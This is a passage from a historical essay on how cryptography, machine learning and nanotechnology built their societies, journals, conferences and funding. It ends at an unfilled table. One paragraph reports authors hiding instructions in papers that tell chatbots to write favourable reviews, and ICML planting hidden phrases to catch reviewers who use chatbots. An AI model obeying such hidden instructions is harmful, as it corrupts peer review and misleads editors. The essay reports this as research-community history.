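- Authors and journals could ignore the whole procedure.

Davida was on the panel and wrote the only dissent. He thought it hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. He also argued that weak commercial encryption was a greater danger to the country than open research, and that the NSA should simply stay ahead of everyone else. An NSF advisory panel called the scheme unnecessary that July. Critics doubted that it could work, since it did not cover mathematicians abroad and, as the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* pointed out, any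 competent mathematician in the area could do such research.

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers, at a time when the whole field published fewer than a hundred a year. The agency saw a security problem in two of them, and both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Landau wrote in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that authors had sent in more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA no longer gave exact figures but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld a paper at its request.

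In 1984, Pierce called the scheme a failure and said researchers had almost completely ignored it. That is hard to reconcile with the later count of 500 submitted papers, although nobody seems to have counted the papers that authors never sent. The ACM panel found the scheme still running in 1994 and saw no long-term chilling effect, but Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then fell apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Counts of submitted papers also leave out people who avoided the subject. Pierce mentions one scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA control of his research.

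The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might appear before anyone could stop it. The scheme could not prevent that, because authors were free to refuse. But it did give the agency an early look at much of the field's work, and it let researchers publish without a legal fight over each paper.

Relations had changed by 1987. The previous July, Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had applied for a US patent on a way for people to prove who they are without revealing the secret that identifies them. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order in January at the US Army's request. By then the three had presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. Shamir told the organisers of a forthcoming conference that they were legally required to destroy their copies of the paper. The organisers alerted colleagues, scientists at Bell Labs made calls, and a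 New York Times reporter prepared a story. The order was lifted two days after the calls reached the NSA. Shamir publicly thanked the agency for its help behind the scenes, but the agency would not comment. Landau thinks the order would probably have been withdrawn anyway, because the Army had not known that the inventors were foreigners or that the work was already public.

### A society that owns its venues

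Shamir's colleagues could react this quickly because cryptographers were by then meeting regularly. The Crypto conferences began in Santa Barbara, California, in 1981, and a European meeting followed in 1982. Several other meetings took place in the same period, and people at Crypto '82 thought somebody should coordinate them. David Chaum, who had organised the conference, proposed an international society. According to David Kahn's report, reprinted in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, the society was intended to coordinate and sometimes run meetings, and to publish a bulletin announcing them.

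This became the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Its planning committee had seven members, and only Chaum gave a university address. Four worked for communications or computing companies, one at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, and Kahn was a writer and an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*. The society helped sponsor the European meeting at Udine, Italy, in March 1983, and that series became Eurocrypt. The *Journal of Cryptology* followed in 1988. Cryptography had its conferences and society several years before its main journal, whereas in AI the journal came nine years before AAAI.

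NSA staff also attended the meetings. In *The NSA about academic cryptographers*, Wong quotes a report on Eurocrypt 1992 from the agency's internal newsletter. The report's author admits to a prejudice against the more philosophical work on zero-knowledge proofs, the area of Shamir's 1986 invention.

The society's members elect its officers and directors, and the board appoints the journal's editor-in-chief and chooses who runs each conference. One newsletter (IACR, 2002) carried the Crypto programme, calls for papers for Eurocrypt and the journal, and board minutes. Springer, a commercial publisher, produces the journal and the proceedings of the main conferences, but authors have normally assigned their copyright to the society.

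This arrangement matters most if the publisher and the researchers fall out. A publisher that owns a journal can raise its price, replace its editors or close it. Machine-learning editors who objected to a commercial publisher's terms in 2001 had to resign and build up another journal, but the IACR could take its editors, reviewers and conferences to a different company. The society can also decide how freely its authors share their work. Since 2000 it has run the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where anyone can read papers for free. The archive's editors screen submissions but do not referee them, so a new result can circulate within days. Its public date helps to settle who had it first, and its authors can still send it to a conference or the journal for full review.

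The IACR had about 1,700 members in 2013, compared with the few dozen researchers Wallerstein counted in the field in 1982. For 2025 it scheduled three large conferences, Eurocrypt in Madrid, Crypto in Santa Barbara and Asiacrypt in Melbourne, as well as specialist meetings.

### Customers and standards

Academic cryptographers needed salaries as well as conferences and journals. They had a small NSF budget and some money from the NSA, which had funded only four grants by 1983. Companies were also beginning to need people who understood codes. Hellman had made this argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, saying that businesses now kept and moved valuable information by computer, which they had not done in the 1940s. Inman heard the same from researchers and industry leaders on a visit to California, and found that the problem was not yet on the NSA's agenda.

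By 1982 American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, according to a press estimate that Pierce quotes. Universities across the country were offering courses in cryptology. RSA's inventors also had a commercial outlet in RSA Data Security, which dates from the early 1980s. By 1991 the company had sold its digital-signature technology, which proves who sent an electronic document, to customers including Apple, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and Sun.

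Inman remembers the market differently. He says there was "no demand" for encryption outside governments for years, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than he had feared. Early sales support his account. American exports of cryptographic devices came to only $1.8 million in 1979, though that was more than double the year before. But a company can need cryptographers well before most of its customers buy encryption. The employers of the IACR's planning committee members suggest that such jobs existed by 1982, and researchers who held them did not depend on the NSF or the NSA for a salary.

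The NSA then put more effort into technical standards, which determine what companies build. It had already influenced the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, which banks used widely. Corrigan-Gibbs found from declassified documents that the agency had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the compromise made searching every key 256 times easier. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a longer key, without success.

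In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for civilian computer security standards to a civilian agency, with the NSA as adviser, although critics said the NSA still dominated. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) dates a real change of policy to the mid-1990s, when the NSA moved from delaying the use of cryptography in private networks to helping secure them.

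### Rogaway's criticism

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much of the world's electronic communication the agency and its partners were collecting. Two years later Rogaway used the IACR's Distinguished Lecture, at Asiacrypt in Auckland, to argue that this was partly cryptographers' failure. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) says that most academics in the field treat it as a deep and politically neutral game. He says they produce impressive mathematics quickly, but ordinary people still have almost no privacy in their electronic communication. Rogaway thinks that cryptography always affects who has power over whom, so researchers are responsible for how their work shifts that power.

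For his main evidence, Rogaway compared the influence of two papers from the early 1980s. In 1981 Chaum showed how to hide who is writing to whom by passing a message through a series of computers, each of which removes one layer of encryption and shuffles the message with others before sending it on. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a precise definition of secure encryption and a way to prove that a scheme meets it. Each paper had around 4,000 citations by 2015. For each one, Rogaway listed the ten most cited papers that cite it and where they had appeared. Nine of the ten that cite Goldwasser and Micali appeared at leading conferences in cryptography, computer security or theoretical computer science. The ten that cite Chaum appeared in entirely different venues, none of them devoted to cryptography. Although Chaum had started the IACR, the work that grew out of his paper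 mostly developed outside its conferences.

Rogaway attributes the split between Chaum's line of work and Goldwasser and Micali's mainly to tone. Papers in Chaum's line begin with a social problem, while papers in the other line begin with a scientific question. He argues that a difference in rigor doesn't explain the split, because cryptographers welcomed secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result without showing each other their data, before it had definitions or proofs, even though it is harder to define formally than Chaum's problem.

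Twenty papers are a small sample, and they are better evidence that two communities separated than of why they did. Chaum's successors have their own meeting, the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, where Rogaway found close attention to surveillance and to the people who would use the tools. Another possible explanation is therefore that privacy research became a separate specialty, in Mullins's sense, and that many of the politically minded researchers moved into it.

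Rogaway also criticises differential privacy, which adds random error to a database's answers so that nobody can learn much about any one person in it. He thinks this treats the database's owner as trustworthy and the people who query it as the threat, when the owner is often the greater danger. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, replied that an organisation can use it to restrict its own analysts, and that in one version everybody keeps their own data. Rogaway accepted both points but predicted that cost and habit would nearly always lead to a central database.

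Other cryptographers told Rogaway that the field deserves credit for tools such as Tor, which hides who is communicating with whom, and the encryption program PGP, because both rest on its ideas. He agrees that this is partly true, but says that outsiders built the tools from old, basic techniques and that academics showed only modest interest in them.

Several people who responded in writing agreed with Rogaway. Senderek (2015), on a cryptography mailing list, called the moral dimension a fundamental part of the subject. The blog post *Asiacrypt 2015* (2015) described the lecture's political focus as refreshing, and *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, written by someone who was then a graduate student, described the essay as reassuring. People who disagreed or were indifferent had less reason to write, so these responses are a poor guide to opinion in the field. Conference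 attendance may be a better guide. Real World Cryptography, an annual meeting that began in 2012 to bring researchers together with the engineers who build secure systems, was drawing more people than Crypto by 2015. This did not reassure Rogaway, who asked why a field with such practical origins needed a separate conference for the real world.

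## Machine learning and control of its journals and conferences

Cryptographers founded their own society before they had a main journal, so they could set terms for its publisher. Researchers in machine learning, the part of AI concerned with programs that improve with experience, started with a journal owned by a commercial publisher. In 2001 most of its editors resigned in favour of a free journal run by researchers. Conferences later became more important than either journal, and they now receive more papers than their reviewers can handle well.

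### Workshops, a journal and a rival conference

The first machine learning workshop, an invitation-only event, met at Carnegie Mellon in the summer of 1980. Its organisers, Ryszard Michalski, Jaime Carbonell and Tom Mitchell, published selected papers as a book, *Machine Learning*. In June 1983 they held a second workshop, with 33 papers, at a manor house owned by the University of Illinois.

Mostow (1983) circulated *Report on Machine Learning Workshop*, a draft account of the second meeting, by e-mail and asked for corrections. Mostow thought the meeting's main lesson was that programs should learn gradually, building on what they already know. Thomas Dietterich, another participant, replied that this wasn't particularly important. He thought the workshop's theme was how a program can justify what it has learned. The participants shared a subject and knew one another's systems well, but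 did not yet agree on the subject's main problems.

Three years later they had a journal, *Machine Learning*, published by the Dutch company Kluwer. In its founding editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) explained that the journals *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science* accepted papers on learning but had published fewer than the amount of research would suggest. Langley hoped that a specialised journal would improve the quality of the work and strengthen the sense of community. Langley expected some readers to object that it would split AI, and answered that nobody can study learning without also studying how a program represents and uses knowledge, so the new field would have to stay connected to AI.

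Langley also wrote that machine learning shared AI's preference for symbols over numbers, though it did not exclude numerical methods. Neural network researchers, whom the main AI centres had shut out, were building their own conference. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a model showing that artificial neural networks could work in principle, and Yaser Abu-Mostafa organised a workshop on it at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* traces the conference's growth from 75 people at that workshop to about 150 at a 1986 meeting in Santa Barbara. About 600 came to Denver in November 1987 for the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS).

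Abu-Mostafa, who chose the papers for Denver, describes the planning in Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*. The organisers chose "processing" over "computation" for the title because their sponsor was the information theory group of the IEEE, the engineers' institute that had published Hellman's papers on cryptography. Two of them were liaisons to physicists and neuroscientists. Abu-Mostafa wanted to reject a paper by a fellow organiser, but the conference's chairman, Ed Posner, overruled him. He also insisted that posters were equal to talks, and presented his own paper as a poster to prove it. Posner later set up the foundation that runs the conference, so NeurIPS, like the cryptographers' meetings, does not belong to a publisher.

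The invitational workshop held in 1980 grew into the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). When ICML returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2006, it drew about 500 researchers from 28 countries, according to the Machine Learning and Inference Laboratory's *R.S. Michalski gives a banquet address*. At the conference, Carnegie Mellon announced the first machine learning department in the United States, with Mitchell as its head.

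### The editors resign

By the late 1990s *Machine Learning* was publishing work on neural networks, statistics and symbolic learning, and its editorial board had grown accordingly. Researchers could now send papers to each other over the internet, but the journal's publisher, Kluwer, restricted access to its articles.

Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in 2000. According to JMLR's history, she modeled it on an earlier free journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The website opened in June 2000, and some authors moved their submissions there from *Machine Learning*. Talks with Kluwer, the publisher of *Machine Learning*, about prices and access went badly, and members of that journal's board began resigning in July 2001. Several of them discussed the dispute at a workshop in Germany, and JMLR invited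 the entire board to join. Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, coordinated a joint letter.

The letter went out on 8 October 2001 with forty names, about two-thirds of the board. Mitchell signed it, as did the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001), the signatories wrote that fifteen years earlier, papers did not circulate easily and a new field was lucky to find a commercial publisher. They argued that the subscription to Kluwer's journal, $1,050 a year for an institution and $120 for an individual, now mainly kept readers out. Authors received none of the money, so the signatories thought authors should at least get the widest possible readership. JMLR let authors keep their copyright and post their articles on their own websites.

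Robert Holte, the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, replied five days later, pointing out that Kluwer had loosened its rules over the past year (Holte, 2001, *Machine Learning journal*). Articles were free on its website from acceptance until they appeared in print, and authors could post them on their own pages at any time. Holte concluded that the articles were already universally accessible. This overstated the access, because after the first six months or so a reader without a subscription depended on each author to have put the paper online. A Boston Globe article from that November, which JMLR reprints, says that Kluwer changed its policy on personal websites after the mass resignation. Holte's letter makes that unlikely, although the individual resignations from July onwards may have contributed to the change.

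Holte had a better case on the price of the paper edition. An individual subscriber paid Kluwer $120 for about 1,350 pages, or 9 cents a page, while MIT Press charged just under 30 cents a page for printed copies of JMLR. A library paid $1,050 for the same Kluwer volumes, or about 78 cents a page.

JMLR's more serious problem was its lack of a reputation. Holte told the Globe that a journal could not call itself the field's flagship, whoever was on its board, until it had a record of attracting many highly cited papers. Tenure committees already knew what a paper in *Machine Learning* was worth. Shai Ben-David, who stayed on the old board, worried that the editors of an online journal with no page limit would always be tempted to accept one more paper. Kaelbling replied that the same people were doing the same work. In *The future's bright, the future's online*, Gavaghan saw the resignations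 as a message to tenure committees too, since so many senior researchers were vouching for a journal with no history.

JMLR quickly gained its reputation, and in the 2002 citation rankings it was first among 74 journals in artificial intelligence. *Machine Learning* survived, as Holte had hoped, and passed to the publisher Springer, but by 2012 it ranked 33rd among 108 journals, while JMLR ranked eighth.

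JMLR already existed when the editors resigned, which helped a great deal. Shieber (2012), in *An efficient journal*, reverses the order when he writes that they resigned in order to establish it. JMLR had been publishing for about a year when the letter went out, so the editors could leave together without a period in which authors had nowhere to submit. Young authors also took less of a risk, because most of the people whose judgement had given the old journal its standing were now reviewing for the new one.

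### A journal without a bank account

JMLR charged neither authors nor online readers and carried no advertising. For years it had no bank account. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist whose small firm later printed the journal, added up what it cost to run. Professors edited it unpaid in their spare time, a student looked after the website, and MIT provided the server. Kaelbling herself paid about $15 a year for the web address. Authors did their own typesetting, as computer scientists usually do, and nobody paid for copy-editing, which Shieber says Kluwer had not done either.

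The journal's largest expense was an accountant for its tax forms. After a correction from Kaelbling, Shieber put the cost at about $6.50 an article over nearly 1,000 articles. Publishers were then taking in an average of about $5,000 an article.

This figure excludes almost all the labour. Universities paid the editors' and reviewers' salaries, as they did for people who reviewed for Kluwer. It is fair to conclude that when academics review for free, the rest of the work can cost very little, at least in a field whose members can build their own submission system. Shieber did not expect other disciplines to publish so cheaply.

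Relying on volunteers also carries a risk of administrative mistakes. A publisher who commented on Shieber's article pointed out that JMLR had lost its tax-exempt status, and Kaelbling admitted that she had lost track of the paperwork. MIT Press's print edition had fewer than 100 subscribers in late 2001 and lost money, and the press ended the arrangement after 2004. Neither problem interrupted the free online edition. Kaelbling handed over to a new editor-in-chief in 2009, and JMLR has changed editors several times since then, so it no longer depends on its founder.

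The journal also gave researchers a way to publish conference papers cheaply. In 2006 Neil Lawrence and two colleagues needed to publish a short volume of proceedings for a workshop at Bletchley Park. Springer replied dismissively and quoted a prohibitive price, as Lawrence recalls in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (2015), so he asked JMLR whether it had considered publishing proceedings. The idea met some scepticism until Hinton proposed something similar. The proceedings series began in 2007 and now publishes the papers from ICML.

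Machine learning researchers protested again when the publisher of *Nature* announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Lawrence and Dietterich drafted a statement against it. AI News (2018) reported that thousands of researchers had promised not to submit papers, and that Dietterich cited the 2001 resignations as a precedent. The journal still began publication in 2019. The earlier protest had removed an existing journal's editors, whom Kluwer could not easily replace, but a boycott of a new journal works only if nearly everyone in a very large field keeps to it.

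### The Canadian programme

Neural networks had a place in the machine learning community by 2001, but most researchers preferred other methods. In Vancouver in 2004, about 15 computer scientists, biologists and engineers asked the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit body with mostly public funding, to support work on neural networks. Mel Silverman, a physician who recommended programmes to CIFAR, did not share most computer scientists' low opinion of them. CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years.

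Hinton led the programme, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, for its first decade. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, names Bengio and David Fleet among those who proposed it with him, and Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among its early members. CIFAR had supported Hinton since 1987, when he moved to the University of Toronto and joined CIFAR's first programme. The new programme's goal, as proposed in 2004, was to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to use the results to build machines that learn in a similar way.

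A million dollars a year does not buy much research when researchers at many universities share it. CIFAR spent it mostly on bringing researchers together. Its members stay at their own universities, and CIFAR pays for two or three meetings a year for each programme, plus some research money. It commits for at least five years at a time, with an outside review before each renewal. This is close to paying for an invisible college, the informal network that Price described.

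Good records of that contact survive from before neural networks became fashionable. The first summer school, in 2005, took 28 students. The August 2007 timetable in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists Hinton teaching an efficient way to train networks with many layers, now called deep learning, Bengio lecturing on deep architectures, and other tutorials on human vision. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which uses the programme's current name, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. The first renewal came four years before 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's university, easily beat every other program at recognising images.

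The programme's effect on the science is much less certain, because most of the claims for it date from after that success. Sandusky wrote for CIFAR on the day of Hinton's Nobel Prize, and Silverman told his story twelve years after the Vancouver meeting. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the government department that funds CIFAR, credited the programme with pioneering deep learning. But in the same evaluation it warned that outcomes were hard to attribute to CIFAR, since other bodies also paid for most of the projects and for the researchers' main work. The evaluation covered 2012 to 2016, so it could not show what the programme had changed in its early years. By the time of the evaluation, the Canadian government was also about to give CIFAR $125 million for a national AI strategy.

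The main rival explanation is better data and faster computers. In 1988 LeCun worked with 9,298 handwritten digits from postal codes. ImageNet, first published in 2009, grew to 14 million labelled images. *Neurons spike back* (2018) also cites a 2009 result in which graphics chips trained a network up to 70 times faster than before.

These changes bore directly on the main theoretical objection to neural networks, which was that training could get stuck in a local minimum, a solution better than those near it but not the best possible. Training a support vector machine, the leading rival method, is a convex problem, so a procedure that keeps reducing the error will reach the best possible solution. Bengio, LeCun and their allies argued that local minima mattered little with enough data, because many of them were nearly as good as the best solution, and that support vector machines became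 unworkable on very large datasets. A dataset of 9,298 digits would have been too small to win that argument.

Neural network researchers had been able to meet at NIPS every year since 1987, so the programme was not their only way to meet. It probably helped most by supporting students and encouraging researchers to continue with an unpopular method. There is no evidence in the records that the approach would have been abandoned without it.

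The programme's best-known members have also written much of the history. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, criticised a 2015 *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He complained that the three, all funded by CIFAR, cited each other heavily and left out the people who had invented important methods first. Schmidhuber had his own claims to defend, but a small network that keeps an idea alive is also in a good position to decide who gets credit for it.

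### Why conferences overtook journals

While a conference talk in most disciplines previews a later article, computer scientists treat a conference paper as the publication itself. Reviewers read the full text, the organisers reject most submissions, and the accepted papers appear in a permanent volume.

Conferences suit people looking for jobs. Authors publishing in *Machine Learning* used to wait up to a year to see an article in print, whereas a student who submits to NeurIPS in May gets a decision by late September, before most academic employers choose whom to interview. JMLR narrowed the gap by promising reviews within six weeks and publishing accepted papers immediately, but publishing in a journal doesn't give authors the chance to meet employers that a conference does. Strict selection, as practised by Abu-Mostafa in 1987, also let hiring committees judge candidates by counting their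 accepted papers.

JMLR adapted to this by agreeing in 2013 to publish a special issue of papers from a new conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It later let leading conferences send some papers straight to the journal if there was time for a round of revisions.

The weakness of conference reviewing is that it leaves authors little time to run another experiment and have somebody check it, because everyone submits on the same day and reviewers have only a few weeks. A rejected author usually sends the paper to the next conference, where new reviewers start again. This is an inconvenience in a small field, but in a large one it means finding new reviewers for thousands of papers, several times over.

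LeCun and Bengio, who founded ICLR, tried to improve peer review by making it more open. ICLR posts submissions, reviews and authors' replies on a public website where anyone can comment. Reviewers stay anonymous, but the whole field can see a careless review, and readers can see the objections to a paper even after it has been accepted. Open review does not change the deadline or reduce the number of papers.

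*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which JMLR's organisation launched in 2022, has no submission deadlines, and authors can revise their papers in response to reviews, which are also public. Reviewers decide whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They do not have to decide whether the work is important, the question on which reviewers disagree most. Hiring committees often want that judgement, however, so acceptance at TMLR is less useful to them. The journal's editors partly restore the old ranking by awarding certificates to papers they consider outstanding.

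### More papers than reviewers

More than 16,000 people registered to attend NeurIPS in person in 2024, about 27 times as many as came to Denver in 1987. The conference received over 21,000 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and ICLR received about 19,000 for its 2026 meeting. With three or four reviews for each paper, NeurIPS needed at least 60,000 reviews in the summer of 2025.

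Reviewers disagreed before most of this growth happened, so growth does not fully explain arbitrary decisions. In 2014 Lawrence and Corinna Cortes, who were in charge of the NIPS programme, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. The conference accepted about 22.5% of papers that year. Two committees that each accepted 22.5% at random would disagree on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or about 35%, of papers. The real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin, and each rejected roughly half of what the other had accepted.

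NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but decisions had not become noticeably less consistent. Committees agree fairly well on which papers are poor and disagree mostly about those in the middle. For a doctoral student with two or three papers, luck with a middling paper can determine whether she gets an interview.

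Chatbots have since changed how reviewers work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes reviewing as compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and says that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. Pangram, which sells software that detects machine-written text, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by chatbots. Pangram stands to gain from a high figure, and nobody can check such estimates exactly.

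Some authors responded by instructing any chatbot, in text invisible to human readers, to write a favourable review of their paper. ICML condemned reviewers who hand over their work to a chatbot, and it also banned the hidden instructions. For its 2026 meeting it divided reviewers into two groups. One could use chatbots for limited help, such as understanding a paper or polishing a review, and the other agreed not to use them at all.

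ICML's organisers then hid their own instructions in the submissions, telling chatbots to include certain unusual phrases in their reviews. When the phrases appeared in reviews by people who had agreed not to use chatbots, the organisers rejected those reviewers' own papers, nearly 500 in total. The method catches only people who paste a chatbot's text without reading it closely, so more reviewers probably broke the agreement than were caught.

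Many researchers now rely less on conferences to spread their work. They post papers online before review, and Adam Gleave, founder of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter by the time it meets. Well-known researchers can skip review altogether, but students keep submitting because they still need acceptances for their job applications.

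## Nanotechnology and the community it left out

The people who made nanotechnology famous have not won over the field, unlike the neural network researchers, who kept posts in other departments after the main AI centres shut them out and eventually prevailed. Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler used the word more narrowly for atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by putting every atom in a planned place. When the US government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, the money went to chemists, physicists and microscopists, most of whom had other aims. The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) described the outcome as one word for two distinct but related fields.

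### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Drexler first published the idea in a technical paper, arguing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981 that machines could guide chemical synthesis by holding reactive molecules in position. Most people learned of the idea five years later from *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers about "assemblers", tiny devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists the book's promises: manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler also warned that runaway assemblers could destroy life on Earth, a scenario known as "gray goo".

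Drexler took a doctorate in nanotechnology at MIT in 1991 and turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), a detailed treatment of the physics. The public argument was already well under way. In 1990 *Whole Earth Review* ran a four-part debate that opened with a technical critique by the journalist Simson Garfinkel. According to the introduction to Garfinkel (1990), nobody had publicly challenged whether the machines could work until then. When Senator Al Gore asked at a hearing how long the technology would take, Drexler answered that 15 years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*.

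The community's main institution was the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, which Drexler founded with Christine Peterson. Working scientists were curious enough to attend one Foresight conference, where MIT Technology Review counted about 300 people, including more than 120 from academic or government laboratories. The NSF sponsored a forum there. In his lunchtime speech, Drexler quoted his mentor Marvin Minsky in favour of rudeness as a way to promote scientific progress, then harshly attacked his critics.

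Philanthropists largely kept the work going, according to Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT when *Engines of Creation* appeared, then a visiting scholar at Stanford, and later Foresight's chairman. None of these was the permanent academic post from which a founder usually trains doctoral students. The community also had no laboratory instrument of its own. Its research was mostly calculation, some of it by Ralph Merkle, Hellman's former student in cryptography.

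### A microscope that others could copy

The second community grew up around the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip about a nanometre from a surface and applies a voltage. Some electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, producing a current that depends exponentially on the distance, so a very small change in height alters the current noticeably. Scanning the tip across the surface in rows produces an image that can show single atoms.

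Gerd Binnig and Heini Rohrer built the first scanning tunneling microscope at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. IBM had asked them to study thin films for a supercomputer, but had cancelled the computer by the time the microscope was built. Mody (2009), in *Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge*, describes how they hid the microscope from their managers for a while and persuaded university colleagues to build copies, so that they could point to outside interest as a reason to continue. Many of the first people to build copies had spent sabbaticals at IBM or had students there. IBM's rival Bell Labs also took up the microscope. By 1986 there was an annual conference for microscopists, and Binnig and Rohrer had won a Nobel Prize.

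These laboratories worked on different problems, but judging one another by the same samples gave them a common practice. A group entered the top tier only after its microscope had shown single atoms of silicon. This favoured IBM and Bell Labs, which had the necessary vacuum chambers and knew how to prepare the silicon. University groups that worked in air or water needed another test and settled on graphite, partly because Union Carbide sold slightly imperfect pieces cheaply. By 1989 talks on graphite outnumbered talks on semiconductors at the annual conference. Builders also shared blueprints and the names of suppliers. They copied one another so closely that many used a rubber called Viton to dampen vibration, even though IBM had chosen it because it could survive in a vacuum, which their own microscopes did not use.

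The atomic force microscope, which Binnig and Calvin Quate of Stanford developed during Binnig's sabbatical there, opened probe microscopy to more disciplines. It measures how far a tiny flexible arm bends as it passes over a surface, so it also works on materials that do not conduct electricity. Paul Hansma's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara made early tips by crushing pawn-shop diamonds and gluing the pieces to tin foil with brushes made of their own eyebrow hairs. Young biologists and electrochemists came to learn the technique, and some took a microscope back to their own departments and used it to win tenure.

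Digital Instruments, a company founded by Hansma's colleague Virgil Elings, then made it possible to get a microscope without personal contacts. It advertised in Physics Today and by 1990 had sold more than 300 at $25,000 to $35,000 each.

Mody calls such a group an "instrumental community", held together by building, using and selling one kind of measuring tool. It resembled an invisible college but included companies and their customers. It had almost no institutions of its own. Its members published in many journals and had many funders, and even their own conferences gradually became general nanotechnology meetings. Mody relies on interviews with more than 150 microscopists, whom he found partly through referrals from one another, so people who tried the technique and gave up are probably under-represented.

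As the instrument spread, mistakes also became easier to find. In 1991 and 1992 the microscopists came to agree that many well-publicised pictures taken in air, especially those of DNA, were wrong. Researchers could not check claims about assemblers in this way, because nobody had built one.

### Universities with room for new subjects

Jappe and Heinze (2016), in *Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields*, asked which universities take up a breakthrough first. They counted papers from German and American state universities on two breakthroughs, the tunnelling microscope and fullerenes. Fullerenes are hollow carbon molecules that Richard Smalley of Rice University discovered with Robert Curl and Harold Kroto in 1985. They classed a university as an early adopter if it produced at least five papers in roughly the first five years.

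Six American universities and no German ones were early adopters of fullerenes. Four American and two German universities were early adopters of the microscope, but these were similar shares (16% and 14%) of the 25 American and 14 German universities that Jappe and Heinze found had taken it up at some point. The Americans took the lead with the microscope only in the next five years.

Jappe and Heinze attribute this to the American universities having more people who were free to change direction. A professor can decide to work on something new, but a junior researcher in a professor's group usually needs permission. In the mid-1980s professors made up 52% of the scientific staff at Santa Barbara and 22% at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Growing budgets also help because they let a university add a subject without taking money or posts from an old one. Grants, which reward people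 who move quickly, equalled 54% of basic funding in the University of California around 1980, compared with 8% at Bavaria's state universities.

Reliance on grants could break up even a successful research group. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a team of four quickly became one of the leading groups in fullerene chemistry. One member, Robert Whetten, who was barely over 30, deliberately overspent to get results that would win the next grant. In 1993 he left for the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose offer allowed him to pay his debts, and the collaboration broke up.

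In Munich the problem was a shortage of posts. Binnig led an IBM group at the university from 1987, but as an honorary professor he could not supervise the second thesis that German academics needed for a professorship. His colleague Wolfgang Heckl won a prize for his second thesis but still had to take a post in geosciences, where the senior professors saw little use for the microscope.

Munich fits the theory poorly because it was an early adopter despite having few professors and shrinking basic funding. Jappe and Heinze point to Binnig's presence, but he arrived only in the last year of the early period. All four universities they studied closely had taken up one of the discoveries, so the cases cannot show what distinguishes them from universities that never did.

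### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

By the mid-1990s, American laboratories had thousands of physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers who could apply for nanotechnology funding. In November 1996, staff from several federal agencies began meeting to discuss their nanoscale work. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) traces how these meetings led to workshops, a draft plan in August 1999 and the inclusion of the National Nanotechnology Initiative in President Clinton's fiscal 2001 budget. Others had hoped for a different programme. *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998) started from molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's version of the field.

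The White House asked for $495 million. A staff member told Nextgov (*Congress gives nod to nanotechnology*, 2000) that the important thing had been "getting the science community out to support it". The table gives spending in millions of dollars. The figures for 2000, the year before the Initiative, come from the National Research Council, and the rest come from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding*.

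| Fiscal year | NSF | Defense | Energy | National Institutes of Health | Others | Total |
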